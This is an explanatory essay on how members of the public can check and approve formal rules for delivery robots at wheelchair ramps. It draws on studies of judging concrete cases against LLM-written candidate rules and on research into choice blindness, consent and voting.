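Both shortcuts need a second rule to compare with the first. Without one, a person has to judge every case, and 299 cases at ten seconds each take about 50 minutes. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, presents a tool called PICK that therefore asks a language model for about four candidate formulas. The paper also suggests making variants of a single formula, for example by adding mistakes people are known to make. For the ramp, a program could change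 five seconds to ten, or "while" to "when", and ask residents about a case that one version allows and the other forbids.

Boundary cases lie just on either side of a limit, such as a robot that leaves after 4.9 seconds and one that leaves after 5.1. They can catch an engineer's mistake of writing "less than" instead of "at most", but residents can't feel a difference of 0.2 seconds. People can judge boundary cases about what a word covers, such as whether a robot with one wheel on the ramp counts as "on the ramp". *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman et al., 2022) suggests testing someone's understanding of a formula by asking for both correct sequences and near misses. An interviewer could also ask residents for near misses, with a question such as "What is the smallest thing a robot could do here that you would still complain about?"

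### Programmers, students and crowdworkers

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested the idea on software with 15 people who write Python. Lahiri describes them as professional developers, but nine were in academia. In each of three short tasks, participants read a description and had to decide which of five AI-written programs, if any, matched it. Four of the five were faulty.

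With no help, people were right 40% of the time. When they first judged two example results as right or wrong, and an assistant removed the programs that contradicted their judgments, accuracy rose to 84% and people found the work less demanding. With another assistant, they had to supply the correct result themselves, and they scored 64%, which was not reliably better than no help.

In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) worked with people more like a city's residents. They recruited 11 university students who neither had nor were studying for a computer science degree and had never used SQL, the language for querying databases. For each of 240 English questions, an OpenAI model had written many SQL queries, and the software kept up to 16 candidates. The students never saw the queries.

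One task was to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. The software made up a tiny database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. A faulty query returned "Alice" because it matched owners by first name instead of by person. The annotator only had to notice that neither Alice owned both animals.

The query the model ranked highest was right for 59% of the questions. The students' choices raised this to 75%, matching the database experts who had originally labelled these questions. For 12% of the questions, none of the candidate queries was correct, so the students could not have chosen a correct one. The cases also had to be small, so the students saw databases with about eight records on average, compared with 33,295 in those supplied with the benchmark.

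Prasad and colleagues ran the largest experiments, with 50 people per condition recruited through Prolific. All participants needed programming experience, and for two of the three kinds of rule they also needed some familiarity with Boolean logic. One group read the candidate formulas and chose one. The others judged pairs of concrete cases, and PICK identified the candidate that matched their judgments. The table shows the average share of people who got the right answer.

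| Kind of rule | Without cases | Judging cases, formulas hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns for text, such as a valid time of day (4 problems) | 40% | 70% |
| Policies on who may open or edit a file (3 problems) | 44% | 67% |
| Temporal logic about coloured lights (3 problems) | 43–44% | 56% |

The gains were clear on three of the four text problems and one of the three policy problems. Showing the formulas next to the cases made no reliable difference. One of the text problems, on calendar dates, had no correct candidate, and participants weren't told this. Of the people who read the formulas, 26% correctly answered that none worked, compared with 66% of those who judged cases.

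The temporal logic row needs more caution. Its left-hand figures come from earlier studies in which people trained in the logic wrote formulas themselves. The Prolific group started from a list of three to nine candidates that always included a correct one. They did clearly better than the trained people on one problem, but the differences on the other two could be due to chance. Still, a city would want this division of labour, with a model or an engineer writing the candidates and residents supplying the verdicts.

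In the policy experiment, people who judged cases were two to four times as likely to reject every candidate, even though one was correct. Prasad and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so the result is only suggestive. Still, rejecting every candidate is better than accepting a subtly wrong one, because a city would notice that it had no rule but not that its rule was wrong.

Home automation researchers have tried roughly the reverse, deriving rules from behaviour. *Situated Live Programming for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) mentions software that does this for lights and doors, along with research on how people find bugs in their own rules. Deriving a rule from recorded behaviour makes sense when the record shows what the householder wanted. The delivery robots' logs show what the robots did, so a rule derived from them would allow blocked ramps.

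### Can a model write the cases?

In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) asked GPT-5 to write three situations that satisfy and three that violate each of 43 requirements. The requirements came from four small teaching examples and included "Only students can be enrolled in courses". When the instructions included worked examples, 247 of the 258 cases (96%) were usable and agreed with the answer key, compared with 46% without worked examples.

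They then tested the cases on thousands of wrong specifications that students had written over the years. On average, 38% of the wrong specifications went undetected with one case of each kind, 10% with three of each, and 6.4% with five of each. If 12 of a city's 40 rules were wrong, and ten cases per rule (five of each kind) caught mistakes at the same rate, about one wrong rule would go undetected.

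However, every verdict on these cases came from the answer key, not from a person. The requirements also covered only who is connected to what and did not involve timing, so the ramp rule would be harder.

Over three runs, GPT-5's labels contradicted the answer key in 14 cases, nine of which concerned the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 treated "colleagues" as any other professor, as many students had done, but in the key it meant professors who teach a course together. If a model labels a case differently from the rule, residents may well be the ones who should see that case.

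### From verdicts to a better rule

A full review would repeat these steps.

1. Residents judge a first batch of cases, some of them taken from real complaints.
2. A program drops the candidate rules that contradict the verdicts.
3. If no candidate survives, an engineer or a language model writes new ones.
4. The program runs all the earlier cases on the new rules, so nobody has to judge them again.
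5. A solver finds cases on which the remaining rules differ, and residents judge those.
6. The review stops when one rule is left and it also agrees with residents on a run of fresh cases.

PICK already does much of this. It drops a candidate rule after two verdicts contradict it, and a rule can win only if someone has approved at least one case it allows (the experiments required four). A rejected case never counts in a rule's favour, so a rule that forbids everything can't win. When someone rewrites the request, PICK applies the old verdicts to the new candidates.

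The last step needs fresh cases because an engineer who has seen the verdicts can write a rule that fits those cases but few others. If 59 random cases in a row produce no mismatch, the city can be 95% confident that the rule and the residents disagree on fewer than 5% of such situations. To be equally confident that they disagree on fewer than 1%, it needs 299 cases in a row with no mismatch.

In the ramp example, the first round would expose the creeping robot. After the engineer repaired the rule, the second round might reveal the case of the woman who goes home without crossing. Both problems can be fixed by adding a few words to the rule. The phone call is harder to fix, because no formula built from "near" and "blocked" can distinguish someone who wants to cross from someone who is chatting. Either the engineer has to find a new measurable event, such as "facing the road", or the panel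 has to decide that robots should stay off the ramp anyway.

No published study appears to have run this whole loop with members of the public. PICK's participants gave several rounds of verdicts, but the researchers had fixed the candidates in advance. The students in Zhong and colleagues' study answered at most three questions in a row about each item, and the programmers in Fakhoury and colleagues' study couldn't change the request. In all three studies, participants checked programs or rules against somebody else's description, and the researchers had an answer key, which doesn't exist for what Emily Ackerman wants from a robot.

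The time required looks manageable. PICK's sessions on temporal logic took about half an hour for three problems, including a tutorial. At ten minutes a rule, having 20 residents check each of 40 rules would take about 133 hours, or 40 minutes each for 200 people. That is a twelfth of the 1,600 hours that the city in the earlier example could pay for. The city may need to make the work more interesting, though, because some of the students in Zhong and colleagues' study found it boring and said they wouldn't do it again.

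### Situations that never come up

A solver can search only situations that the engineer's vocabulary can describe. If the model doesn't include snow, the solver won't produce a case where a snowplough has half buried a ramp.

Cases can also miss something that the vocabulary does cover. For the rule that only students can be enrolled in courses, the most common mistake among Cunha and Macedo's students was to write that no professor is enrolled. This version passed two cases written by GPT-5 because neither included a professor who is also a student. In the ramp example, a similar missing case would be a wheelchair user who has ordered a delivery and wants the robot to wait for her at the ramp. The five-second rule would make the robot leave with her order.

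Residents can supply their own cases. PICK lets people add examples and edit the ones it shows them, and Prasad and colleagues report that a machine-made case sometimes leads someone to think of a much more interesting one. Once the robots are on the street, every new complaint can become a case that the program reruns whenever the rule changes.

A checklist of conditions to test also helps. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026), a case study of bank transfer software, points out that a rule may go unbroken only because nothing has tested it. An AI that was asked what to check proposed five conditions, including successful and failed transfers, different users and accounts, and several transfers at once. A list for the ramp might include approaches from both sides, one robot and several, and people who cross and people who give up.

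Even a proof can leave such gaps. In Farchi's study, a formal contract written by AI allowed a transfer from an account that the named user didn't own. The proof that the total amount of money never changes was still correct, since theft doesn't change the total. Farchi found the gap by reviewing the contract.

Rare catastrophes raise another problem. A solver can produce an unlikely case in which a blocked ramp leads to a death. Every resident will call it unacceptable, and only a ban on robots would rule it out. Residents' verdicts on cases can establish what counts as a failure, but the city needs a comparison, such as the earlier table of blocked ramps and delivery times, to decide how often a failure is tolerable.

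### Verdicts that change

Small changes in a question can change the answer. In one of Fakhoury and colleagues' tasks, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. When the assistant showed the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the answer 0, everyone correctly accepted it. When it left the answer blank, half the people wrongly wrote 3. Only about five people saw each version, but wording could also affect how residents judge cases at the ramp. "The robot complied with the five-second rule. Is this acceptable?" encourages them to say yes, so they should judge the case before they learn how the rule treats it. The city could also describe the same event to half of them from the robot's side and to half from the wheelchair user's, and treat the case as unsettled if the verdicts differ.

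People also make simple mistakes. Zhong and colleagues' students chose the right option 72% of the time. In Fakhoury and colleagues' tool, wrongly rejecting one correct example removes every correct program. Suppose a resident judges five cases, with a 90% chance of getting each one right. The right rule survives 59% of the time if one contradiction eliminates a rule, and 92% of the time if it takes two. Prasad and colleagues first eliminated a candidate after one contradiction, and many people eliminated every candidate. Raising the limit to two contradictions reduced this by 27% on average.

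Zhong and colleagues never eliminate a candidate rule, but make it less probable when a verdict goes against it. Suppose two rules start out equally likely, and each resident is right 72% of the time. One verdict makes the rule it supports 72% likely, a second that agrees raises this to 87%, and a third to 94%. This corrects for careless slips, but not for a badly worded case that everyone misreads in the same way. It also shouldn't be used to outvote people who want a different rule.

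None of these studies gave the same people the same cases weeks apart, so they can't show how many verdicts about robots would stay the same. A city could check by asking the same people about a few cases again a month later. Some answers would change by chance, since two independent answers from someone who is right 72% of the time agree on a yes/no case only about 60% of the time. If most of the changes are on one case, such as an eight-second wait, that case is probably close to the limit of what people accept.

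Sometimes a person's verdicts contradict each other on the same day. A resident might accept a robot that leaves after eight seconds and reject one that leaves after six, and no time limit fits both. PICK keeps earlier verdicts on screen so that people can compare and change them, though few did so in the experiments. If the engineer asks about the two cases side by side, the resident may correct a slip, or she may explain that she pictured a car coming towards her in the six-second case, which means the rule needs to mention traffic. If she stands by both verdicts and can't say why, the engineer should record the point as unsettled rather than set the limit at seven seconds.

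## Does approval count when people cannot read what they approve?

Suppose a rule for the delivery robots matches every verdict that residents gave on the cases, and the city council wants to announce that residents have approved it. Most residents have never seen the formula and couldn't read it, so it isn't obvious what they approved.

They could have approved any of four things.

| What a resident approves | What the city asks | What a yes leaves open |
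|---|---|---|
| The aim in plain words | "Should wheelchair users be able to cross without a robot in the way?" | Whether the rule achieves the aim |
| The rule's verdicts on cases | "A robot leaves after eight seconds. Is that acceptable?" | Every case that nobody showed |
| The text of the rule | "Do you approve this formula, or this English version of it?" | Whether the resident understood what it allows |
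| The people and the procedure | "Should this panel and these engineers write the rule?" | Whether they got this rule right |

People can easily ask one of these questions and report the result as an answer to another. If 95% of residents want clear ramps, a press release can present that as "95% back our robot rules".

Approval of a procedure means little unless the city describes the procedure. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review of how AI projects involve the people they affect, found that the field lacks shared principles. A city that says "we wrote the rule with the community" could therefore mean that it held a year of meetings or posted one online form.

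### Agreeing to hand over a child

When people approve a rule, they take on some responsibility for it and have less standing to complain about it. This seems fair only if they knew what they were agreeing to and could have refused. Someone who would have signed anything hasn't endorsed the particular document they signed.

People often agree to terms they have barely read. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick-join option. Everyone was shown the terms of service, which should have taken about 16 minutes to read, but students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and half spent 14 seconds or less. The terms let NameDrop share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to give up their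 first-born child as payment. About 98% of the students missed these clauses, and 93% agreed to the terms.

Older people often say that they read such policies, so Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over (*Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, 2022). This time the terms required users to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ", and 83.4% accepted.

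The students and older adults had some excuse. The older adults knew they were helping to evaluate a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, and anyone who noticed the clause could have assumed no court would enforce it. But people behave the same way with real products. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite research in which fewer than 0.2% of more than 48,000 visitors to software sellers' websites opened the terms.

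In ProMarket, Obar blames companies as well as users, because the companies' sign-up screens help people get past the policies quickly. A city that put a large "Approve" button above a small link to the robot rules would also be helping people skip what they approve. In the student experiment, the few who declined the terms spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who agreed. Slowing people down might therefore help, although careful people may both read longer and refuse more.

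Medicine has a similar problem, since patients often sign consent forms without understanding the operation. One remedy is "teach-back", in which the patient explains the operation in her own words and the doctor corrects any mistakes before she signs. A city could do this with the ramp rule by asking residents "If nobody in a wheelchair is near, may a robot stop here?" and "What must the robots do if someone in a wheelchair changes her mind and goes home?" A resident who can't answer may still approve of the rule's aim, but the city shouldn't count her as approving the text.

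### Defending an answer they never gave

A city could also ask residents why they approve, but a good reason may not show that they meant it. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) give grounds for this doubt in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that large-scale government surveillance of email "ought to be forbidden" as a way to fight crime and terrorism.

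The researchers had rigged the clipboard. When people turned back to the first page, a slip of paper with some of the original statements stayed stuck to the back of the board, exposing reversed versions underneath. The surveillance statement now contained the word "permitted", but the person's rating beside it was unchanged. The researchers asked each person to read three answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three now expressed the opposite of what the person had said a few minutes earlier.

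People noticed slightly under half of the reversals, and when they did, they usually said they must have misread the question. But 69% accepted at least one, and 53% argued for the opposite of their original view so clearly that three independent raters all agreed on which side they were taking. Even when people had chosen 1 or 9, they missed 31.4% of the reversals. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than others.

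The effect also occurs outside moral questions. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then had to justify their choice, but the experimenters had sometimes switched it for the other face. Participants missed 87% of the switches at the time. Researchers have since replicated this "choice blindness" in a variety of domains, according to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014).

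Hall and colleagues think moral opinions are more flexible than people suppose. They don't conclude that the opinions were fake, since that would mean half of Sweden has no views on the most prominent moral issues in its news. For a city, this flexibility means that a resident's sensible explanation of why five seconds is right is weak evidence, because she might have explained 20 seconds just as sensibly.

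Personal involvement may help people notice reversed statements. Politically active participants noticed reversals more often when the statements concerned current issues than when they were abstract principles. Someone who has sat in the road behind a robot might notice a reversed ramp rule faster than someone who hasn't, but this is a guess, because nobody in this study had that kind of experience with the questions.

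### Nobody reads the plans for a bridge

Hardly anybody could approve of a bridge if approval required understanding its engineering. People drive over bridges without seeing the load calculations and take medicines without reading the trials, and most of us would call this reasonable. We can't check the engineering, but we can know things about the engineers and the system they work in. Four of these things matter most, and a city can ask whether each is true of its robot rules.

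Bridge collapses are widely reported, so their rarity is good evidence that the engineers who design bridges can be trusted. A bad formal rule, however, can fail without anyone noticing. A company that counts only violations will report a perfect record for the creeping robot, so a useful record has to count complaints and injuries, including those that occur while the robot is following the rule. Language models have so far done poorly at writing formulas, which is a reason not to give them the trust that engineers have earned.

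The person who checks the formula for the ramp should not work for the delivery company, just as a medicine's manufacturer doesn't decide whether it can go on sale.

If the permit fines the company only for breaking the rule, nobody is liable when the rule itself is wrong. The company can say that it complied, the engineer can say that residents approved the rule, and the residents had no way to see the mistake. Somebody who could have found the mistake, such as the city or the firm that certified the formula, has to bear part of the cost.

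People also need a way to object that leads to a change. Patients can report side effects, and a regulator can withdraw a drug. Emily Ackerman objected on Twitter, but a phone number, a deadline for an answer and an official with the power to suspend the robots would be better.

Residents can check all four conditions without knowing formal logic, for instance by asking who pays the checker. But the conditions justify trust only on questions where experts have a track record, which include braking distances but not how long it is fair to make someone wait.

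### Would they have refused a wrong rule?

Approval is evidence that a rule is right only if people would be less likely to approve a wrong one. (Here a right rule is one that matches what residents want once they see what it allows.) A likelihood ratio measures this:

LR = P(approve | right rule) ÷ P(approve | wrong rule)

One approval multiplies the odds that a rule is right by a ratio, which is the approval rate for right rules divided by the approval rate for wrong ones. Suppose people approve 80% of right rules and 70% of wrong ones. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14. If the rule was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the odds go from 1 to 1.14, and the probability that it is right goes from 50% to 53%. The city can conclude almost nothing from the 80% unless it also knows the 70%.

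| Approve right rules | Approve wrong rules | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the rule is right after one approval, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 53% |
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| 100% | 93% | 1.08 | 52% |

The last row is NameDrop, where 93% of the students accepted terms that required them to give up a child. Even if every student would accept fair terms, a student's agreement could raise the probability that the terms were fair from 50% to only 52%.

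A refusal can be more informative than an approval. If people approve 80% of right rules and 70% of wrong ones, they refuse 20% of the right rules and 30% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 0.67. One refusal therefore lowers the probability that a rule is right from 50% to 40%, a bigger change than one approval produces. That is a good reason for the city to read the refusals first.

To learn how often residents approve wrong rules, a city has to show them some. It could include decoys in each batch, such as the version that permits the creeping robot, after warning residents that some of the rules are deliberately faulty. With 100 verdicts on decoys, the city would know the approval rate to within about nine percentage points. The measured rate would probably still be too low, because engineers can make decoys only from mistakes they already know about, and the mistakes they have missed are likely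 to be harder for residents to see too.

### A bigger vote can make things worse

If each resident has an 80% chance of approving a correct rule and a 70% chance of approving a wrong one, a simple majority vote will not filter out the wrong rules. With 100 residents voting independently, a wrong rule would win a majority more than 99.99% of the time.

A higher pass mark can separate right rules from wrong ones. If 200 residents vote and a rule needs 75% approval, a right rule passes about 97% of the time and a wrong one about 7%. A large vote can therefore be useful even when each resident's judgement is weak, but the city has to know both approval rates to choose the pass mark. Residents also have to make their mistakes independently. If all 200 read the same summary and it leaves out the flaw, they will approve the wrong rule as readily as the right one, and no pass mark will separate the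 two.

When people are wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the result worse. Suppose each person answers the yes/no question "Is this rule right?" and has a 45% chance of being correct. The chance that a majority of 101 independent voters is correct is

Σₖ₌₅₁¹⁰¹ C(101, k) × 0.45ᵏ × 0.55¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.16

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are correct. The mathematician Condorcet worked out this effect in the 18th century.

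| Voters | Majority correct if each is right 45% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 11 | 37% | 63% |
| 101 | 16% | 84% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Voter accuracy below 50% is realistic, since people in the 2023 capture-the-flag experiment scored that low on rules that allowed a loss. A city with voters like this would do better to ask them a question they get right more than half the time, such as whether a particular robot's behaviour is acceptable.

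### The public sets the aims and experts write the rules

Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, went further and didn't ask the public about rules at all. They wanted to know how a chatbot should answer questions about mental health. They argued that asking people about a rule mixes up what people want to happen with what they predict the rule will cause. Someone who wants a user in a health crisis to survive might prefer an answer that makes things worse, only because she doesn't know its effects.

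They therefore split the work, and did so separately for general questions, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations.

1. Around 300 Americans discussed online which outcomes a chatbot should bring about or avoid. GPT-4 turned the statements that had support across demographic groups into draft objectives, such as "The user avoids impulsive actions."
2. Seven mental health experts improved the wording.
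3. Another 300 or so people voted on each reworded objective and on the whole set. An objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in the least supportive group.
4. The experts wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of question. One was to acknowledge a user's distress immediately.
5. For each rule and objective, experts said whether the rule would help, hurt or make no difference. The score was the share who said "help" minus the share who said "hurt", so five helps and one hurt among seven experts would give 0.57.

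A language model then graded the chatbot's answers against the rules, giving more weight to rules with higher scores. On 65 answers, its grades correlated at 0.84 with mental health experts' ratings of how well the answers served the objectives. This shows that the rules capture what experts think, but the study didn't follow users to see whether they were better off.

Support for the sets of objectives was 96% to 98% overall and at least 92% in every demographic group. A mental health policy from an earlier, similar process got 76%. Konya and colleagues suspect that support was higher for the objectives because people agree on aims more easily than on policies. That is probably right, but it makes the 96% less informative. Nearly everyone would vote for compassion however the experts had worded it, and nobody tested whether the public would have voted down a faulty objective. We therefore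 don't know how much more likely people are to approve a good objective than a faulty one.

The vote after the experts' rewording is the step most worth copying, because it gives people a chance to catch changes in meaning. Participants in Anthropic's public constitution did not have that chance.

The public did not vote on the rules, and questions of value are not fully separate from questions of fact. One rule for high-risk users discourages unsolicited advice on personal decisions and gives "You should just break up with your partner" as the example to avoid. Whether that rule should apply when the partner is violent is partly a question of values. The scoring also gives every objective equal weight in the average, so the public's ranking of the objectives does not affect a rule's weight. A rule that helps the public's top objective and hurts its last can get the same score as a rule that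 does the opposite.

The experts' own approval was also a poor guide. Before scoring a rule, they said whether they personally supported it. Their support correlated slightly negatively (−0.17) with how useful the rule was for predicting the expert ratings, while the scores from step 5 correlated positively (0.23). Both correlations are weak and could be noise, but they suggest asking experts what a rule will do rather than whether they like it.

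For the robots, the public would vote for "Nobody in a wheelchair should have to wait in the road", and engineers would set the limit in seconds. But they could argue that either a two-second or a five-second limit serves that aim, so the panel would still have to judge cases around the limit.

### Checking a model of your own opinions

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) did show people formal models, but each person saw a model of their own views. ARIA cited the project as an example when it invited research on public deliberation about specifications. The project took place at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors to organisations such as food pantries. The non-profit wanted an algorithm to recommend who should get each donation, which meant weighing recipients' needs against how far volunteers have to drive. Over a year, 23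 people from its staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations took part.

Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, who differed in travel time, poverty rate and other factors, and chose one from each pair. Software used these choices to learn a weight for each factor, and scored recipients by the weighted sum. Fifteen people also wrote their own scoring rules by hand. A researcher then showed them both models as graphs without saying which was which, went through the cases where the models' choices differed from each other or from the person's own, and asked which model represented them better.

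Ten people chose the model that the software had learned, and five chose the one they had written by hand. Among the 14 people with full results, the learned models matched people's choices on 50 new pairs 83% of the time on average, and the handwritten models 78%. One learned model matched only 56%, barely better than a coin toss. So in this study a city could compare the model each person endorsed with the choices that person went on to make.

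The comparison also changed some people's minds. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, and decided while writing her rules that size shouldn't matter. A man from a recipient organisation rejected the learned model, although it matched 90% of his choices and his own model matched 76%, because he believed that principles, not case-by-case decisions, should settle the policy. His refusal suggests that he was approving a particular way of setting the policy.

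Still, both models came from the participant's own answers, so nobody had the chance to reject a stranger's model. Choice blindness suggests testing this by showing some people another participant's model as if it were theirs and counting how many object.

The final algorithm combined everyone's models. For each donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and higher-ranked recipients got more points. Participants thought the staff should have the most influence, so the staff's models got 46% of the votes. When the researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations, it spread the food more evenly than the staff had, without lengthening the drives.

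Participants generally said the algorithm was fair and that they trusted it. One volunteer called it fair but trusted the organisation less after she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. A city that opened its models to residents should expect some similar loss of trust.

A weighted sum of about eight factors is much easier to read on a graph than a formula with "until" in it, and participants spent four or five sessions of about an hour on a single policy. Forty robot rules would take far longer. The project also left out the people who eat the food, partly because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them and partly because they knew little about how the donations worked. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. For the ramp, this would be like asking the delivery company, its customers and the city to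 approve the rule, and having a charity speak for wheelchair users.
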